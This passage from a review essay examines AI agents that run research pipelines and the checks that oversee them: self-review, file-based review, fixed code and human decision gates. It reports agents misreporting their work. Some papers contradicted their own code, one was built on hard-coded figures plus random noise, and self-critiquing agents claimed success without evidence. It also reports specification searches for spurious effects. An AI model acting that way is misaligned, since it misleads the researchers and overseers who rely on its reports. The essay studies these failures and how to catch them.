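For whole research papers, the nearest comparison comes from ResearchArena, where Zhang and colleagues had three coding agents write 117 papers. An automated reviewer gave papers by Claude Code, working alone, an average of 5.45 out of 10, and gave 5.06 to papers from FARS, a multi-agent pipeline built by the company Analemma. The ResearchArena papers cost about $9 each and the FARS papers about $1,040. The comparison is loose because the systems differed in more than the number of agents and the reviewer turned out to be unreliable.

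A research pipeline may still have good reasons to use several agents. Long runs fill up a model's context, and the study of thinking budgets found that single agents can lose their advantage when this happens. Separate agents also let the orchestrator hide the results from the agent that chooses the specification, which is hard to do when one agent handles everything in one conversation.

### Reviewers that grade their own model's work

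Most pipelines end with a review agent, and its scores usually go up from draft to draft. In the 12 runs that Zhu and Wang completed with the first HLER, the average overall score rose from 4.8 out of 10 for the first draft to 5.9 for the second and 6.3 for the last. The review agent had recommended more robustness checks in ten runs and a clearer discussion of identification in eight. Its average score for identification rose from 4.1 to 5.5.

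Some of this improvement may be real, because the pipeline did run extra analyses. But, as in the study of rural women, the model was grading its own work. The data quality score rose from 5.4 to 6.1 even though each paper kept the same dataset. Better descriptions of the variables, which the reviewer requested in seven runs, could explain that rise. The scores don't show whether a study improved or just fit the reviewer's preferences more closely.

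Other research suggests why clarity improved most. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on systems that improve their own work, reports that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. When models revise literary translations, for instance, the gains are mainly in fluency, style and terminology, while faithfulness to the original improves less consistently. Ding and colleagues describe a related problem with the chemistry agent ChemCrow, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its own correct results from flawed ones.

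ResearchArena's three agents also graded their own work at each stage from idea to finished paper, and revised whatever scored too low. Kimi Code scored every revision of its ideas as an improvement, by an average of 3 points, while Codex scored only 35% of its idea revisions as improvements. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that 77% of Kimi Code's papers contradicted their own code or results, compared with 5% of Codex's. Three agents are too few to show that agents that grade themselves generously tend to write unreliable papers, but Kimi Code's self-grading clearly did not reveal the problems in its papers.

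### Reading the paper or checking the files

An outside reviewer that sees only the manuscript is still easy to fool. Zhang and colleagues submitted all 117 papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the paper and scores it on the ICLR conference's scale. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 the researchers estimated for a typical human submission to ICLR 2025.

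The researchers then tested the reviewer on 200 human-written ICLR papers. On average, human referees had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones. The automated reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher, and it favoured accepting 52% of the rejected papers. Because the reviewer barely separates accepted papers from rejected ones, a score near the human average is weak evidence of quality.

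Next, the three coding agents reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. In one of Kimi Code's papers, the program had generated the results by adding random variation to hard-coded benchmark figures. That paper's score dropped from 4.40 to 2.67.

Access to the files does not fully explain the fall, because the reviewers changed as well:

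| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford reviewer, paper only | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Claude Code, with files | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex, with files | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code, with files | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Kimi Code had all the files, yet it gave every group of papers a higher average score than the reviewer that had no files. Its scores averaged 2.8 points above Codex's, a much bigger difference than the fall in scores. A pipeline that accepts papers above a fixed score could therefore accept or reject most of its output depending on which model reviews it.

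Zhang and colleagues conclude that these differences mostly reflect how strict each reviewer is, with little sign of agents favouring their own work. Kimi Code rated its own papers lowest. Codex may be an exception, because it scored its own papers one point above Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers scored Claude Code's about half a point above Codex's. Codex may have favoured its own work, or it may have given more weight to accuracy, since its papers matched their files most often.

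Reviewers can also fail to act on evidence they have. One of Claude Code's papers reported tests on 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. The three reviewing agents still gave it an average score of 5.33, one of the highest in the collection and only slightly below the 5.60 it had received from the manuscript-only reviewer.

### Giving the reviewer something definite to check

A reviewer has less room to be lenient when its task is narrower. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) presents a system built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that accepts a claim of success only if the evidence exists. Before a task runs, three agents must approve a contract listing the files and measurements the task should produce. Afterwards, a program looks up the run in MLflow, software that records experiments. It checks that the run finished, that the files are there and, if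 the contract requires it, that the measurements fall within a set range.

Chen compared three versions of the system on eight small machine-learning tasks. One version had no gates, only prompts that told the agent to reflect on and criticise its work. The agent declared success on all eight tasks, but the check confirmed none of them. With only the final check, two tasks failed for lack of evidence. With both gates, seven tasks passed, and the first gate blocked the eighth because its contract contained placeholder values. The version with both gates took 26 minutes in total, compared with 24 for the prompt-only version.

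The agent with no gates did not have to log anything to MLflow, so the check that gave it zero out of eight may have failed some work that the agent had really done. Chen also counts the two failures in the second version as false claims, although the final check caught both. The first gate helped mainly by finding the problems before the tasks ran.

Each version attempted each task once, and the agent could behave differently on a second attempt. Chen argues that one attempt is enough because a record either exists or does not, but that only makes the check repeatable. The experiment still shows that asking a model to criticise itself is no substitute for looking up the record.

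Using a different model for the review removes only the blind spots that come from having the same model do both the work and the review. When different AI models reviewed Gunsilius and colleagues' minimum-wage analyses, they still approved nearly all of them. Luo and colleagues' auditor did better with access to logs but still made many mistakes.

*FactReview* (2026) describes a system that looks up a paper's references and runs its code before writing a review. The system also checks whether the experiment it ran matches the conditions stated in the claim. For example, a result from a smaller dataset does not count as support for a claim about the full one.

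In a causal study of survey data, an agent could rerun the regressions in the same way, but it could only give an opinion on whether the design justifies the conclusion.

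## Separating reasoning from computation

Rerunning a regression is a useful check only if the code stays the same, and agents may write different code each time. Some developers therefore have a language model propose the analysis and use software written in advance to carry it out.

### What "deterministic" can mean

Developers call several arrangements "deterministic", and these prevent different failures. In the strictest, people write the code for preparing the data and estimating the models before the run starts, and agents choose the inputs but cannot change the code. HLER's current version works this way.

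Other pipelines fix only the order of the stages. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a pipeline of 23 specialist agents for machine-learning theory. Every run follows the same six phases, from a literature review to a final check of the paper, and unfinished work goes back for revision under the same rules. What the agents write in each phase still varies between runs.

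A fixed order can stop agents from skipping a check. In pAI/MSc, a review agent looks for five specific defects, such as missing experimental results or claims with no pointer to evidence. A paper with any of these defects scores at most 4, while a paper close to publication scores 8 or more. But a language model still decides whether a defect is present. Abdelmoneum and colleagues say the system can guarantee that the required files exist, but not that their contents are correct. They have not yet measured how much the structure improves the papers.

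A model can also write the analysis code once, and the pipeline then saves the script and reruns it unchanged. This makes the published number reproducible, but the script may still contain a mistake, or the agent may have tried twenty scripts and kept the one with the most favorable result.

| What is fixed | Failures it can prevent | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Data and estimation code, before the run | Improvised data cleaning, silent changes of method, made-up data after a crash | Wrong variables, weak designs, repeated requests until a result looks good |
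| Order of the stages | Skipped checks, papers passed as finished with parts missing | Any error within a stage |
| A script, after a model has written it | Results that change when someone reruns the analysis | Coding mistakes, analyses chosen for their results |

### How much model-written analyses vary

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured how much results change when a model writes the code afresh. They gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 12 yearly files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to write code for five steps:

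1. Combine the files.
2. Mark which appointments were reappointments.
3. Calculate the reappointment rate for each organisation and year.
4. Regress that rate on the number of appointments.
5. Plot the result.

The models received the instructions either all at once or one step at a time. The researchers also tried four settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. They ran each combination ten times, for 480 attempts in total.

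The output files nearly always had the right columns and data types. They matched a human analyst's files least often at the second and third steps, before the regression. Runs with identical settings also produced different results, even at a temperature of zero, so a zero temperature does not make a model deterministic. The estimated slopes differed in size and sign. In most runs, the relationship was not significant, which matched the analyst's result, but a few runs produced t-statistics that would have supported the opposite conclusion.

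The differences came from small decisions that the instructions left open. Some programs left out a file or read the years differently. When two records tied in a sort, how the program broke the tie determined which counted as the first appointment. About 1.5% of the 3,718 records (roughly 56) named no organisation, and keeping or dropping them changed the regression sample.

Crashes were a separate problem. Gemini Flash 3 completed every run when it received all the instructions at once, and none when it worked step by step, because its second script always got the file paths wrong. The models in this study could not see an error message and try again. An agent can, so it would probably have fixed the paths. It would have had less reason to reconsider the 56 records, because a program that drops them runs without an error.

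The study covers one task and one dataset, and the human analyst's choices were not necessarily the best. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers, and looking at the spread of results. Fixed code gives a single answer, which is easier to audit but doesn't show how much the result depends on decisions such as what to do with records that don't name an organisation.

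### The hand-off in HLER

HLER's current version, which Zhu and colleagues describe, gives data construction and estimation to separate components that run R scripts without calling a language model. They are still called agents. The work passes between the two sides as follows:

1. The language model proposes a question and a design, and criticises the design.
2. The orchestrator records the variable definitions and the model specification in RunState, the shared record.
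3. R code builds the sample from those definitions.
4. R code estimates the model and runs the diagnostic tests.
5. The pipeline stores the scripts and results, and the language model drafts the paper from them.

Anyone with access to the data can then rerun the scripts without a language model.

One run used the China Health and Nutrition Survey to study the New Rural Cooperative Medical Scheme, a public health-insurance programme. The question was whether the scheme affected inflammation, measured by the level of C-reactive protein in the blood. The design was an event study that compared rural residents with urban residents before and after the scheme's rollout in 2006. A request for it might look like this, although the layout here is only an illustration:

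| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | C-reactive protein |
| Treated group | Rural residents |
| Comparison group | Urban residents |
| Event | Rollout of the scheme, 2006 |
| Reference period | Last survey wave before the rollout |
| Estimator | Event study with person and wave effects |

A program can check such a request before computing anything, and reject it if a variable does not exist or the code does not support the estimator. A standard model for this request is

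yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + Σₖ βₖDᵢₜₖ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the protein level of person i in wave t, α is a constant for each person, and γ is a constant for each wave that accounts for changes affecting everyone. D is 1 if the person is rural and the wave is k waves after the rollout, and 0 otherwise; k is negative for waves before the rollout. The sum leaves out the reference wave, so each β measures how much the rural-urban gap in one wave differs from the gap in the reference wave.

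If the two groups had been following parallel trends, the β values for the waves before the rollout should be close to zero. The pre-trend test checks whether they could all be zero at once:

W = b′V⁻¹b

In this formula, b is the list of early estimates and V contains their variances and covariances. Suppose there are two uncorrelated early estimates, one 3 standard errors below zero and the other 1 standard error above. Then W is 3² + 1² = 10. If both true values were zero, W would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time in a large sample, so the test rejects parallel trends at the 5% level.

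In the actual run, the R code found a large deviation before the rollout (t = −4, p < 0.001), and the joint test rejected parallel trends. The result went into the record whether or not it suited the paper. The language model's early drafts then understated the problem and suggested that restricting the sample might fix it. Later rounds of review treated the problem as a reason not to publish, and the researcher in charge declined to approve the study.

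Passing the test would have been weaker evidence than failing it, because the early estimates in a small sample can be so imprecise that the test misses a real difference in trends.

Tested code for this kind of analysis already exists. R Observatory's *eventstudyr* page describes an R package that estimates event studies, plots the coefficients and tests key hypotheses. The package's automated tests cover 80.8% of its code, and a newly written script has probably been tested less.

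### Verdicts the agents cannot change

*Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (Dawid, Harting and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of labour more strictly. Its pipeline, Agentic Econ Lab, has seven teams of agents that cover the work from finding a question to reporting the results. The estimation agent fills in a form that names the outcome, the explanatory variables, any transformations, and the sign that theory predicts for each coefficient. A fixed program then estimates exactly that specification and labels the result "estimated", "fragile" or "inestimable".

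The agent can describe the program's label for a result but not change it. For example, the program labels a result fragile if the correlation between the regression's errors in one period and the next is 0.9 or more. It also does not estimate a model in which the same data series helps to build both the outcome and an explanatory variable for the same period, because the two would be related by construction.

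The rules also limit specification search. Reviewers see the proposal before anyone sees an estimate. If the program rejects a specification, the agent may propose one repair, which must keep the same outcome and hypotheses. The final report lists every specification the program fitted.

Dawid and colleagues ran the pipeline 26 times on one topic in macroeconomics. The program labelled 15 results "estimated" and 8 "fragile", and it rejected 3 specifications because too few observations overlapped. One of those three had 12 usable observations and needed 32. The program tested 35 predictions, of which the data supported 5, contradicted 6 and left 24 undecided. Agents free to search for support would probably have found more of it. The many undecided results may also reflect short data series.

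The pipeline records provenance as well as results. When a team finishes a piece of work, the program adds a signature calculated from the contents and a secret key. The orchestrator checks the signature before another team reads the file, so it can detect any change made after signing. All 996 checks passed. A separate record stores fingerprints of the data-preparation scripts, the software versions and the dataset record. If someone repeats the data preparation and gets a different result, these fingerprints help show what changed.

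Provenance also matters when data are missing. Across the 26 runs, the pipeline could not retrieve 39 of the 316 data series it sought. It substituted simulated values, labelled them as simulated, and kept them out of every regression. A program also checks the numbers in the final report against the stored results, much like AutoResearchClaw's registry, but it does not check that each number appears in the right place.

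### Fixing the instructions when the code cannot be fixed

Fixed code works best when the data already exist as a table. If the information is scattered across laws and government reports, somebody has to find the documents and interpret them. *Deep Research on a Loop* (Afonso, Galiani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this work, called DRIL, that keeps the instructions fixed rather than the code.

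One agent turns the researcher's aim into a protocol that defines the variables, the permitted answers, the countries or firms to cover, and the sources to prefer. A second agent applies the protocol to each country or firm in turn and may not add variables or reinterpret the rules. It must support each answer with a verbatim quotation and its location, or record what it searched for if it finds nothing.

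Afonso and colleagues used DRIL to update a database of tax expenditures, the revenue that governments give up through exemptions, deductions and similar provisions. The run covered eight Latin American and Caribbean countries and used about $21 of model calls. It produced 136 evidence records from 129 sources. The agent filled all 181 cells that required a category, such as whether a country publishes regular reports, but only 16 of the 48 that required an amount.

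The researchers trace the empty cells to a protocol rule that required a country's figures to come from the same report and year, so that they could be compared. Many reports gave figures for only some taxes, and the agent recorded a gap instead of mixing sources. Because the rule is written down, a researcher can see which gaps it caused and relax it for the next run. But a bad rule affects every country in the same way.

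In DRIL, a language model still chooses and reads the sources, so data collection is not deterministic. For example, Argentina's report left out the total for value-added tax in pesos. The agent added two rows of the table to get 11.9 trillion pesos, and noted that it had done so. The sum is reasonable, but the agent made a judgement during collection. DRIL includes a later stage in which another agent compares each answer with its source, but the researchers did not run it. The 181 filled cells are therefore evidence of coverage, not accuracy.

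### Reproducible but wrong

Fixed code repeats a bad choice exactly. Dawid and colleagues' main example began with the question of whether AI-controlled regulators could reduce risk in the financial system. The agent proposed regressing a financial stress index on interest rates and economic growth, with no variable that measured regulation by AI.

Three language models, standing in for the economists who would normally review the work, rejected both the proposal and a revision. Under its rules, the pipeline then sent the original proposal for estimation with the objections attached. The program fitted it to 127 quarters of data, and every number in the report that needed a source had one. The estimates could still be accurate without answering the research question.

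This was typical of the 26 runs. The reviewing models rejected every specification, but the program still fit 23 of them. None of the regressions contained a variable that the pipeline had linked to the economic model it was meant to test.

Choosing a variable is hard to assign to either side of the division because, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, it involves both judgement and computation. In the insurance study, "rural" could refer to where people live or to their official household registration, and in China the two can differ. Software can apply either definition without error, but deciding which one fits the scheme requires knowing who was eligible. The wrong definition would put some people in the wrong group every time the script ran.

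Shared code also spreads mistakes. If each agent writes its own program, a bug in one may affect only one paper, and comparing runs might expose it. A bug in HLER's R code would affect every study that used the faulty function, and rerunning the scripts would reproduce the error.

### What fixed code gives up

The first version of HLER offered four types of analysis: ordinary regression, fixed effects, difference-in-differences and event studies. Zhu and Wang note that many economic studies need other methods. Regression discontinuity, for example, compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as an age limit for a benefit. A pipeline without that method has to drop a question that calls for it or answer it with a less suitable design. The current version has also used a machine-learning method to adjust for confounding, but somebody has to add and test each new method.

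Fixed code also handles unusual data poorly. Two of the first version's 14 runs stopped because a fixed-effects model did not converge on a sparse subsample. The pipeline logged the error and waited for the researcher to change the sample. Stopping is safer than inventing data, but a good programmer might have found a valid way to continue.

Agentic Econ Lab loses more capability because it bars language models from writing any of the code for its economic models and uses a fixed program to translate the equations instead. The program could handle only 5 of the 16 equations in the main example, and it did not produce a complete working version of any of the 78 models in the 26 runs. Many of those models may have been badly specified, but a capable coding agent could probably have implemented more of them.

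The best argument for letting agents write the code is that they are now capable engineers, as Kirgis and colleagues' study showed. An agent can adapt a method to an awkward dataset or build a new one that isn't on any predefined list. If the pipeline saves the script, other people can still rerun and inspect it. Restricting agents to a short list of regressions may exclude the most original research.

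Coding errors explain only part of why these pipelines fail. Most of the programs in Cui and Alexander's study ran and produced valid files, yet they disagreed about the answer. The agents in Gunsilius and colleagues' trials were skilled enough to run hundreds of tests, which made it easier for them to find effects that did not exist. Zhu and colleagues found that removing deterministic processing made failures more common, but faulty data handling or code was rarely the main defect, even in unconstrained runs.

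That reply works only if the pipeline also limits what agents can ask the fixed code to do. An agent that can submit 300 requests and report only one can search for a significant result as easily as an agent that writes its own regressions. HLER's review agent can request further analyses after reading the results, which leaves some room for such a search. Logging every request at least lets readers see how many were made, and Agentic Econ Lab goes further by allowing only one repair.

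The two positions are easier to reconcile if agents write new methods before they see the results. An agent could write an estimator and test it on simulated data with a known effect. A person could then review the code and freeze it before the agent sees the real outcomes. This would keep much of the flexibility while preventing the agent from adjusting the method to get a better result. Review takes time, so this makes sense mainly for methods that nobody has already implemented well. For other methods, Dawid and colleagues suggest that agents call software that economists already use and trust, such as Stata.

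## Human decision gates and where to place them

One example of a human decision gate is a person reviewing an agent's new estimator before the agent sees the real outcomes. Fixed code can run a regression reliably, but a person still has to judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the design supports a causal claim. Each gate takes some of the reviewer's attention, so developers can use only a limited number and have to choose where to put them.

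### The three gates in HLER

To the question and publication gates in HLER's first version, Zhu and colleagues added one for the identification strategy.

| Gate | What the researcher reviews | What stays hidden | What the researcher can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Candidate questions that agents have screened for feasibility | All estimation results | Any or all of the candidates; the agents can write a new batch under different restrictions |
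| Identification strategy | The proposed design and the case for it | The final estimates | The design |
| Publication | The manuscript, the results and the record of the run | Nothing | Publication |

In an event study, one regression produces both the pre-trend test and the estimated effects, so a pipeline that shows the test at the second gate has to hide the estimates.

In HLER's study of rural health insurance and inflammation, the question passed the first gate because it was plausible and the outcome was an objective blood measurement. The study failed its pre-trend test at the identification stage, but the researcher did not reject it until the publication gate. That stopped a misleading paper from going out, but rejecting the study earlier would have been safer, because a researcher who has seen a striking estimate may be tempted to excuse a weak design.

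### Binding decisions and advice

Hiding the results makes the first two gates a form of pre-commitment. A researcher who approves a design before seeing the estimate can't approve it because of the estimate. Preregistration has the same purpose but is voluntary. Zhu and colleagues argue that a gate enforces the commitment by default, so that avoiding it takes deliberate effort. Lock Before Reveal imposes a similar order on an agent, and particle physicists follow one when they keep a result blinded until colleagues approve the analysis.

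A decision gate works only if the pipeline cannot continue without the decision. The reviews in Agentic Econ Lab were only advisory, because the program still estimated most of the specifications the reviewing models had rejected. Kirgis and colleagues' 48-hour ban on writing was also advisory, because the agents could release themselves from it.

Even a binding gate applies to only one run, so a researcher who dislikes the result can start again with another question. Zhu and Wang warn that trying many of HLER's questions and reporting only the significant one is automated p-hacking. Twenty runs would cost between $16 and $30. If the tests were independent and no effects existed, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%.

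HLER logs every question it generates, including the ones the researcher rejects, so a reader with the logs could see how wide the search was. Zhu and Wang say this does not solve the problem of multiple testing. The logs would also have to cover every run on the dataset, since a researcher could otherwise publish only the log of the successful run.

### A model of how much attention a gate deserves

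Zhu and colleagues also derive a formula for dividing a researcher's attention. For each stage of the pipeline, the researcher has one unit of oversight. A share λ goes to a gate at that stage, and the rest goes to general supervision of the workflow. The best share is

λ* = (1/ψA) ln(χnψA / ψZ)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the other symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of candidate outputs the agent produces before it picks the best one.
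- χ describes how much the candidates differ in quality. When χ is low, a few are far better than the rest. When it is high, they are all much alike.
- ψA is how productive attention is at the gate.
- ψZ is how productive attention is in general supervision.

The formula comes from an equation for the quality of the stage's output, Q:

ln Q = ln B + ψZ(1 − λ) − χn e^(−ψAλ)

B is the quality of the best candidate before any oversight. The model draws each candidate's quality from a Fréchet distribution, which has a long upper tail, so the expected quality of the best of n candidates is proportional to n^(1/χ). If χ is 2, the best of five candidates is on average about 2.2 times as good as a single one.

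The middle term is the benefit of general supervision. The last term is what Zhu and colleagues call the coordination burden, the difficulty of managing many candidates and fitting them into the rest of the work. Attention at the gate reduces it. The researcher should keep moving attention to the gate until the gain there no longer exceeds the loss from supervising everything else less closely:

χnψA e^(−ψAλ) = ψZ

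Solving this for λ gives the formula. For example, suppose χ = 2, n = 5, ψA = 5 and ψZ = 1. The ratio χnψA/ψZ is 50, its natural logarithm is 3.91, and dividing by 5 gives 0.78, so the researcher should spend 78% of the available attention at the gate.

If the agent produces only one candidate and attention at the gate does little good (ψA = 0.4), the ratio falls to 0.8 and the formula gives a share of −0.56. A share can't be negative, so the best choice is zero, and the stage should run without a gate.

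| Change from the first example | χnψA/ψZ | Best share for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.78 |
| Twice as many candidates (n = 10) | 100 | 0.92 |
| Gate twice as productive (ψA = 10) | 100 | 0.46 |
| General supervision twice as productive (ψZ = 2) | 25 | 0.64 |
| One candidate and a weak gate (n = 1, ψA = 0.4) | 0.8 | 0 |

A more productive gate needs less attention in this example because a short review already removes most of the burden.

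Some of these results follow directly from the model's assumptions. Zhu and colleagues assume that the burden equals χn when there is no gate, and that general supervision cannot reduce it, so more candidates or a higher χ must call for more attention at the gate. The assumption about χ is questionable, since outputs of similar quality might well be easier to manage. A more general version in the paper's appendix changes the scale of the burden but still makes it grow with both χ and n.

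The assumed equation also gives gates an implausibly large effect. In the first example, quality is more than 8,000 times as high at the best share as with no gate. Zhu and colleagues did not estimate χ, ψA or ψZ for any pipeline, so the 78% is only an illustration.

The model offers even less guidance on where gates should go. It gives every stage its own unit of attention, so gates at different stages never compete for the same person's time. It therefore can't show whether three gates are better than eight. Its most useful result is the zero case, which gives conditions under which a stage needs no gate.

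The model also includes a measure of how familiar a task is to the language model. Familiarity raises or lowers B but does not appear in the formula for the best share. Zhu and colleagues still predict that gates will prevent the most failures on unfamiliar data, where more runs fall below an acceptable standard and a gate can raise them above it. The prediction could fail for very unfamiliar data, because those runs might fail with or without a gate.

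### Seven schedules for intervening

The most direct evidence on placement comes from AutoResearchClaw. Liu and colleagues ran the pipeline on ten machine-learning topics under seven intervention schedules, from full autonomy to approval of all 23 stages. They inserted scripted interventions at the stages each schedule covered, with no live participants. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

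| Schedule | Stages with an intervention | Average score | Valid papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 4.03 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 4.28 | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, final quality check | 5.08 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 5.03 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
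| CoPilot | All six stages named above, plus extra pauses when the system is uncertain | 7.27 | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 4.86 | 3 of 7 (42.9%) |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 5.19 | 5 of 10 (50%) |

The acceptance rates exclude runs that produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, CoPilot had seven accepted papers and Gate-Only had five.

Early guidance made experiments feasible. On one topic, it cut the design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But early guidance did little to stop the finished papers from claiming too much. Late guidance kept claims closer to the results, but it could not help a run whose experiments had produced nothing usable. Four of the ten Post-Experiment runs ended without a valid paper.

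Humans intervened at three stages in each of Pre-Experiment, Post-Experiment and Gate-Only, so comparing them shows the effect of placement. Gate-Only, which split the interventions between early and late stages, had five papers accepted, while the other two had three each. That favours intervening at both ends of the pipeline, though a difference of two papers could easily be chance.

The study of cross-validation methods scored 8.0 with a well-placed intervention and 4.0 when run autonomously. The autonomous run's results did not distinguish the methods. Under CoPilot, the script included instructions to check that the methods produced different results, that the slowest one fitted the time limit, and that the paper contained no claims absent from the logs. The resulting paper compared nine procedures with measurable differences between them.

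Both of those scores came from the pipeline's own final quality check. Liu and colleagues do not clearly identify the judge for the other topics. If the same check scored every topic, the guidance given in CoPilot reached the stage that did the scoring, which could have inflated CoPilot's results.

A separate comparison on 25 topics had a clearer method and found a smaller benefit. Two AI reviewers examined the code, the runs and the analysis, and gave CoPilot 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596. Most of the difference was in the analysis of results.

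Liu and colleagues attribute Step-by-Step's lower score to approvals at unimportant stages, which they say added noise without information, but this explanation is incomplete. Step-by-Step covered the same six stages as CoPilot, and according to the paper, the guidance at each stage was identical across schedules. To explain the whole gap, approvals without guidance at the other stages would have had to lower the score by about two points. Variation between runs or CoPilot's extra pauses may explain part of the gap.

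### Guidance in other pipelines

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, describe PaperClaw, a pipeline that lets a person step in at any stage. They found little difference between one paper from a completed autonomous run and one from a guided run on a different topic, both scored by Claude. The text reports a tie at 7.0 out of 10, but the results table gives the autonomous paper 6.5. The two papers had the same scores for soundness and experimental rigour, and the guided paper's main advantage was clarity.

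Another autonomous run stalled before it had any measured results, and its draft scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that human guidance mainly helps the weakest runs. This is plausible, but they did not have a person take over the stalled run to see whether it would recover.

PaperClaw also sets some commitments without human input. Before any experiment, it records the baselines, dataset, main metric and target result. Each hypothesis has its own success criteria, which the system is not allowed to loosen later. With these in place, a person may have less to add.

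In Queen, Ciucă and colleagues' *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a scientist chooses the next hypothesis between rounds of autonomous work. One test was predicting how mutations affect proteins. The median rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements was 0.551 for a run steered by a specialist and 0.531 for an autonomous run. The steered run's model did better on 134 of 217 datasets. The difference is statistically significant across datasets, but there was only one run of each kind, so it could still be due to chance differences in how the runs developed.

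The specialist could look at earlier results before choosing a direction. This was reasonable because the final score came from data withheld from the agents. In a causal study of survey data, seeing results first would make a specification search more likely.

### Placing gates by the cost of reversal

Economic theory has no test set to settle whether a model is right, and a mathematically consistent model can still misdescribe the market it is supposed to explain. *pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a workflow for turning an economic puzzle into a formal model with propositions and proof sketches.

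Nine language-model checks look for specific faults, such as a proof that skips a case. A check can describe a fault and recommend returning to an earlier stage, but it cannot certify that the work is correct. When a check finds a fault, the run pauses and the researcher can accept the recommendation, override it with a recorded reason, edit the work or end the run. Four agents, one of them a sceptic, also propose ways to approach the puzzle. Their disagreements go to the researcher unresolved, which avoids the risk of agents agreeing on a wrong answer.

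The workflow also stops at six scheduled points, whatever the checks find. Zhu and colleagues place human decisions where a mistake would be hardest to reverse. The strictest stop is for the equilibrium concept, the definition of a stable outcome in the model, because every later proposition depends on it. An overstated interpretation is less urgent because the researcher can correct it at any time.

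The same reasoning applies to empirical work. In one HLER run, the agents studied whether insurance for urban employees in China increased older people's use of outpatient care. People often joined the scheme around retirement, and poor health can affect when they retire, so the data could not separate the effect of insurance from that of health. Early drafts made a causal claim anyway. Later drafts corrected this by reporting only an association, but by then it was too late to choose a question the data could answer.

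Zhu and colleagues evaluated pAI-Econ-claude by running five tasks with and without the workflow. They used the same model for both versions of each task, but the model varied across tasks. A language model and a human economist who knew the researchers scored the manuscripts without knowing which ones the workflow had produced. The two evaluators agreed on the better manuscript for every task.

| Task | Preferred manuscript | Usefulness with workflow (1–5) | Usefulness without workflow (1–5) |
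|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Without workflow | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Drug procurement | With workflow | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Nutrition and the wider economy | With workflow | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Nutrition labels | With workflow | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Food and agriculture | With workflow | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The prompt for the nutrition-label task falsely described the US candy market as a monopoly. Without the workflow, the LLM built its theory on this premise. With the workflow, a check found the premise false, the researcher agreed, and the agents modelled competition between two firms. A later check found a false claim in the two-firm model about who benefits from simpler labels, and the agents rewrote the claim.

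Zhu and colleagues planted the false premise to test that check, so the task is a favourable example. Leaving that task out halves the average gain in usefulness, from 0.50 to 0.25 points.

In the human-capital task, by contrast, the workflow simplified the problem so much that it lost parts of the mechanism the evaluators considered important, such as school quality and barriers to migration. The checks flagged the risky assumptions, but the most serious errors remained. Passing several checks can therefore make a researcher confident in work that is still wrong.

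The workflow used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the model's usage allowance as the plain prompt, received more expert input, and included a library of standard economic models. The comparison therefore can't isolate what the human decisions contributed. *Adrasteia*, which presents a similar workflow for economic theory, treats human intervention as a way to preserve originality and accountability rather than a fallback when the model fails. It too reports only limited pilot evidence.

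### Approval by habit

A gate is useful only if the person at it makes a real decision. AutoResearchClaw's interventions were scripted, so they show where good guidance helps, but a real person approving all 23 stages might get tired or distracted and do worse. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is called automation bias. Zhu and colleagues designed HLER's gates with this risk in mind, but they did not record how long researchers spent at each gate, what they looked at, or whether other researchers would have decided differently.

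The best available data on approval rates comes from coding agents. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of these requests.

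Most of the requests were probably safe, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. The website Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. Anthropic was using the data to justify a new default setting for its own product, but one would expect vigilance to fall over a long series of similar requests.

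Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully because they see fewer of them and each one matters more, or plans may give them more to disagree with. HLER's three gates resemble plan reviews more than permission requests, though less so if one researcher supervised a hundred runs and faced up to 300 decisions.

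Approval by habit could also undermine AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause, which determines when to consult the researcher. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled the system, and lets stages with high approval rates proceed. If a researcher approves everything without reading it, the system will learn to stop pausing for review.

### What a person adds

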